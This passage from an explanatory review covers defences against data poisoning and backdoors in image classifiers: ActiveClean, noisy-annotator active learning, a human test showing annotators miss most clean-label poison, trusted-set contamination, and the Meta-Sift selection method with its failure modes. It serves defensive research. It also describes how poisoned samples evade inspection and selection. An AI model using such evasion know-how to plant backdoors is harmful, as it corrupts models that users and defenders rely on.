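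1. Draw a batch of records, usually 50, in which records with a larger loss gradient have a higher chance of selection.
2. Let the analyst clean the batch.
3. Compute the gradients of the cleaned records and divide each by the record's probability of selection.
4. Combine these with the gradients of the records that were already clean, and update the model.

As with GraNd, a large gradient marks a record that would change the model strongly, so cleaning it is a good use of the analyst's time. The division in step 3 corrects for the uneven selection. A record that is four times as likely to enter the batch gets a quarter of the weight when it does, so on average the update points the same way as if the analyst had cleaned everything. This works only if every record has some chance of selection, so ActiveClean draws records at random instead of taking the top of the ranking.

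One experiment used about 240,000 records of payments from drug companies to doctors, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. The model had to recognise payments that broke the rules of a research project. It found 66% of them when trained on the dirty data and 97% when trained on fully cleaned data. With ActiveClean, it found 92% after 10,000 records had been cleaned. To reach 80%, ActiveClean needed just over a tenth as many records as an active learning method that chose the records the model was least certain about.

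Part of this advantage comes from a list of records known in advance to break certain formatting rules. ActiveClean drew only from this list, which the active learning method did not have. Without the list, ActiveClean was still more accurate than active learning on two other datasets. When Krishnan and colleagues also replaced its gradient-based selection with uniform sampling, it was slightly worse than active learning on one of them and about equal on the other.

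The dirty model also has to be a reasonable starting point. Once 45% of the records in one dataset and nearly 60% in another were corrupt, it was better to train only on a cleaned random sample. This agrees with the microscopy results, where the students' labels were poor and a few hundred expert-checked images were nearly enough.

*A Survey on Data Cleaning Methods for Improved Machine Learning Model Performance* (2021) lists two drawbacks of ActiveClean. It works only with convex models, and the user has to specify the model, its gradient and when to stop. In a convex model, such as logistic regression, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. For other models, including the neural networks in most backdoor research, ActiveClean's updates may lead to a worse solution than training on clean data would. ActiveClean would also be slow to find a learned backdoor, because samples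 that the model already fits have small gradients.

### When the reviewer is wrong

ActiveClean assumes that the analyst always restores the true record. Bernhardt and colleagues allow for mistakes but treat each answer as an independent draw, so that further opinions eventually reveal the most common answer, which they take as the truth. But the most common answer can be wrong if reviewers share a misunderstanding. If the first reviewer makes the same mistake as the original annotator, the vote is 2–0 for the wrong class and the image leaves the list for rechecking.

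In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) start from unlabelled images, with one unreliable annotator and a very small labelling budget. They request a label for an image similar to the suspect one rather than asking about the suspect image again, because the same person would probably repeat the error.

Shafir and colleagues build on active learning strategies that choose typical images, each of which represents its neighbours. If such an image has a wrong label, the strategy treats the surrounding region of the data as covered, even though the label gives no correct information about it. Shafir and colleagues therefore run a filter for wrong labels after each small batch and ignore the flagged images when choosing the next one. The region then counts as uncovered, and the strategy selects another image from it.

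The filter is a version of AUM adapted to work with only a few labels per class, where the original flagged most samples as wrong. The adapted version trains only a linear classifier, on features that another network learned without labels. It still sometimes overestimates the number of errors, so Shafir and colleagues treat at least 10% of the flagged images as clean in the next round.

On CIFAR-100 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, this generally produced more accurate models than the same strategies did without the filter step. The improvement persisted when Shafir and colleagues gave every strategy a perfect filter before training, so at least part of it came from choosing better images rather than from removing wrong labels.

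Finding a substitute is harder when the mistakes are real, because images that are hard to label tend to have neighbours that are too. Asking about one neighbour after another could use up the budget on a region where the annotator is usually wrong. Shafir and colleagues made a second version that gives less weight to neighbours of flagged images when the estimated error rate is high. It did slightly better than the first on CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong.

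A team cleaning an existing dataset can use the same idea by deleting a doubtful sample when many similar ones remain. This takes less work than several reviews, but it isn't suitable for rare classes, where each sample is hard to replace. Shafir and colleagues acknowledge that asking again can make sense when several annotators are available or when the first is likely to reconsider. A second opinion is most useful from someone who wouldn't make the same mistake, such as a pathologist checking a student's boxes.

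## Whether human inspection finds poisoned samples

Active learning assumes that the oracle answers correctly. Correct answers don't protect against clean-label poison, because the problem is in the image rather than the label. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how often people notice poisoned images, to find out whether inspection could supply the small set of trusted samples that many defences start from.

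### A test with 48 annotators

Zeng and colleagues made 16 small datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. They poisoned the same 100 images every time, so differences in the results come from the attack and the annotators, not the choice of images. Three professional annotators inspected each dataset. The 48 annotators came from three data-labelling companies, and each saw only one dataset. A web page showed an image with its label, and the annotator decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

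| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed (%) | Poison among approved images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86 | About 9.5 |

The last column is calculated from the reported error rates, including the 9.1% of clean images that annotators wrongly rejected. For attacks that changed only the image, inspection lowered the share of poisoned images from 10% to about 9.5%. The annotators did little better than chance, since rejecting a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90% of the poisoned ones.

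The label-only attack assigned random wrong classes. The ten attacks that changed both image and label included BadNets, Blend with random noise, WaNet and Dynamic. The five that changed only the image were CL, Hidden Trigger and three versions of Narcissus, so the last row of the table depends heavily on one family of attacks. The figure for label errors comes from only three people. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues note that resolution could affect the result.

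The test measures how well people find poisoned images when they don't know what to look for. The instructions for repeating it, in *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023), advise against looking at the paper's examples of poisoned images first. Annotators who had seen the trigger would probably find more poisoned images, but a defender rarely has an example to show them.

### Why checking the label is not enough

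An annotator checking whether labels are correct will reject an image of a dog labelled "cat" without having to notice that it contains a backdoor trigger, but will approve an image of a cat with the same trigger and label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends label audits for the first kind of sample, called dirty-label poison. For the second kind, clean-label poison, it recommends examining the network's internal representations or changing how the network trains.

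The annotators seem to have relied on the labels, although the task also asked whether the image was clean. They missed mislabelled images with a trigger about as often as mislabelled images without one, even though the trigger was a second reason to reject them.

To find clean-label poison, a reviewer has to judge whether someone has altered the image, and often can't tell from a single image. The standard version of Narcissus changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, which in a small photograph can look like noise or compression. The reviewer needs something to compare the image with, such as the original file or many other images with the same label. In a set of same-label images, the reviewer can check whether some share a pattern unrelated to what they show.

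A reviewer who finds such a pattern can also add it to images from other classes and check whether the model then assigns them to the suspect class. Zeng and colleagues didn't try either comparison, so it isn't known how much these would help. Triggers that differ from image to image would be harder to find this way.

### How clean a trusted set has to be

Missing a tenth of the poison might seem acceptable, but the approved images may serve as the reference for another defence. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and describe access to a trusted clean set as a standard assumption. Zeng and colleagues deliberately contaminated the trusted sets of five defences:

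| Defence and measure | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set (%) | Result with poison (%) | Chance or no defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, poisoned samples found | 1 of 100 | 99.95 | 3.1 | 50 |
| MNTD, AUC for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 | 50 |
| I-BAU, attack success after removing a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6 | 81.8 | 97.4 |
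| Neural Cleanse, attack success after removing a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8 | 62.7 | 97.4 |
| MW-Net, accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 70.0 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that these defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison in the trusted set, but only I-BAU's set contained less than 1%. The sets for Frequency Detector and MNTD contained exactly 1%, while those for Neural Cleanse and MW-Net contained 3% and 20%. The experiment supports the warning that poison in the trusted set weakens these defences, but it doesn't show that less than 1% is enough to weaken all of them.

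I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some of the trusted images and fine-tune the model on them to remove the link between trigger and target class. Poisoned images in the trusted set restore that link. I-BAU adds its trigger to fewer images, which Zeng and colleagues think makes it more sensitive to contamination. ASD was somewhat more tolerant, as it still worked with three poisoned images among its 100 seeds.

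### The odds for 250 samples

A defender without a trusted source might draw the reference set at random from the suspect data and hope that it contains no poison. If a share r of the data is poisoned and the dataset is large, the probability that n random samples are all clean is

P(no poison) = (1 − r)ⁿ

BaDLoss, for example, needs 250 clean samples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random draw of 250 has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁰) of being clean and contains 2.5 poisoned samples on average. For a 95% chance of a clean draw, the poisoning rate would have to be about 0.02%, or ten samples in 50,000.

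Attacks that need very few poisoned samples are less likely to contaminate the reference set. With 25 poisoned images in 50,000, as in the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10, a random set of 250 images has an 88% chance of being entirely clean. Larger reference sets are more likely to include a poisoned image. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, repair backdoored image-and-text models using 20,000 images that they assume are clean. A random set of that size is more likely than not to be clean only if fewer than about one image in 29,000 is poisoned.

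To show how much inspection would help, the next table uses the error rates from the human test to calculate the probability that 250 approved samples contain no poison, if 1% of samples are poisoned before inspection. It assumes that annotators make errors at the same rates as in the test, and that when two reviewers check a sample, their errors are independent.

| Selection | Image and label changed (%) | Only the image changed (%) |
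|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no inspection | 8 | 8 |
| Approved by one reviewer | 74 | 9 |
| Approved by two reviewers | 96 | 11 |

Inspection is therefore worthwhile if the attacker has changed labels. Reviewers can reject anything doubtful, even though this discards some clean images, because a reference set needs only a small part of the data. Even a second reviewer barely helps against clean-label poison. The figures for dirty-label poison may be optimistic, because people tend to become less attentive when their target is rare, and two reviewers are likely to overlook some of the same images.

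### Automatic selection

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automatic ways to select 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class of CIFAR-10. Each did worse than random selection against some attacks.

One of the five reverses ABL's ranking and treats the samples with the highest loss after five epochs as clean. When a fifth of the dataset had random wrong labels, about 90% of the images it selected were mislabelled, because wrong labels also cause high loss. Under the BadNets attack, 33% of the target-class images it selected were poisoned, the same share as in a random draw.

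### Meta-Sift

Meta-Sift, their own method, starts from the idea that a model trained only on clean samples should predict poisoned ones badly. It looks for the part B of the dataset that maximises

sum of loss(θ_B, z) over all samples z outside B

where θ_B is the model trained on B. Each class must have the same number of samples in B, and B must contain at least half of the dataset. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead, where a high weight means that the sample probably belongs in B. It then works as follows:

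1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. During a second pass, train the classifier together with a small network that turns each sample's loss into a weight. Samples with high weights have more influence on the classifier, while the objective favours low weights for samples with a high loss.
3. Repeat the first two steps from different random starts, normally to get five pairs of networks.
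4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur every image at random, and let each pair assign weights to a different set of altered images.
5. Average the weights and keep the highest-ranked samples in each class.

Like DBD, Meta-Sift treats high loss as a sign that a sample may be poisoned, which works only while the classifier hasn't learned the trigger. Meta-Sift trains briefly, but its first epoch includes all the poisoned samples, and networks can learn some triggers within two epochs. Meta-Sift also alters the images, which may help by damaging the trigger. In a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10, it could select about 5,170 images without including any poisoned ones, but only 280 when it didn't alter the images.

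When Meta-Sift selected the usual 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, none were poisoned under any of the twelve attacks, in three runs each. It also had 100% precision on traffic signs, photographs of celebrities and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. I-BAU worked as well with Meta-Sift's selection as with a set known to be clean. On traffic signs poisoned with BadNets, the attack success rate was 10.7% with the selected set, 12.6% with the clean set and 96.6% with a random draw from the poisoned data.

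Perfect precision is a little less impressive for attacks on a single class. Only 100 of the 1,000 selected images come from that class, so three runs test 300 choices per attack. If 1% of those choices were wrong on average, a perfect result would still occur about 5% of the time. Perfect precision across many attacks and datasets is much stronger evidence.

Precision also depends on how many images the user wants. On the traffic signs, the selection remained highly precise up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, under the Narcissus attack. Zeng and colleagues say this is enough for most defences that need a trusted set, but too few to train a good model directly.

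### Where Meta-Sift can fail

Meta-Sift assumes that most samples in every class are clean. It still worked when 40% of the samples in the attacked classes were poisoned, but at 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from those classes were poisoned. An attacker can break the assumption by outnumbering the clean samples in the target class, which may be small. For example, the patch attack in Alex and colleagues' ImageNet-1k experiment used about as many images as an average class contains. Zeng and colleagues consider a 50% poisoning rate unlikely because poisoning half of CLIP's training data would mean altering 200 million image-text pairs, but that figure is for the whole dataset, not a single class.

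Users also have to choose Meta-Sift's settings without knowing which samples are poisoned. In the artifact appendix, Zeng and colleagues suggest adding Narcissus poison to the suspect dataset and adjusting Meta-Sift until it selects none of it, which users can check because they know which samples they added. These settings should also exclude the unknown attack, according to the appendix, but an attack that behaves differently from Narcissus could still get through.

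Attackers who knew about Meta-Sift added noise to poisoned images to make them look clean to the selecting networks, but no poisoned images were among the 1,000 selected in any of the paper's main adaptive tests. The BadNets result is useful evidence because the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time when the model trained on the full dataset. The Narcissus result provides little evidence, since the noise reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%.

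In an independent comparison, Abad and colleagues found that Meta-Sift was the only defence they tested that worked well on ImageNet-1k, where it kept attack success rates at or below 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, it stopped the attack only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. They measured the final models, not the share of poison in the selected set, so this failure doesn't show that Meta-Sift selected poisoned images.

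*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives further evidence that automatic selection can replace a trusted set. Defences that need clean data succeeded in 23 cases with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, and in 35 cases with a subset split from the full poisoned dataset. The split may have helped by providing more data, in which case some defences benefit more from a larger set than from a small one guaranteed to be clean.

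### Uncertainty-based selection on untrusted data

Zhi and colleagues showed that attackers can craft poisoned samples that uncertainty-based selection is more likely to pick, so the samples sent for labelling can contain a much higher share of poison than the pool. If 1% of a pool is poisoned and active learning selects a tenth of the pool, up to 10% of the selected samples could be poisoned. With clean-label poison, the oracle gives each poisoned sample its correct label, and the sample enters the training set.

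A team that uses active learning on data from strangers should therefore treat the labelled set as untrusted, even if its annotators are careful. Limiting how many samples each contributor can supply to a batch would reduce an attacker's influence. Choosing part of each batch at random would also help, although this could still select poisoned samples already in the pool. If another defence needs a reference set, that set should come from a source the attacker can't reach.
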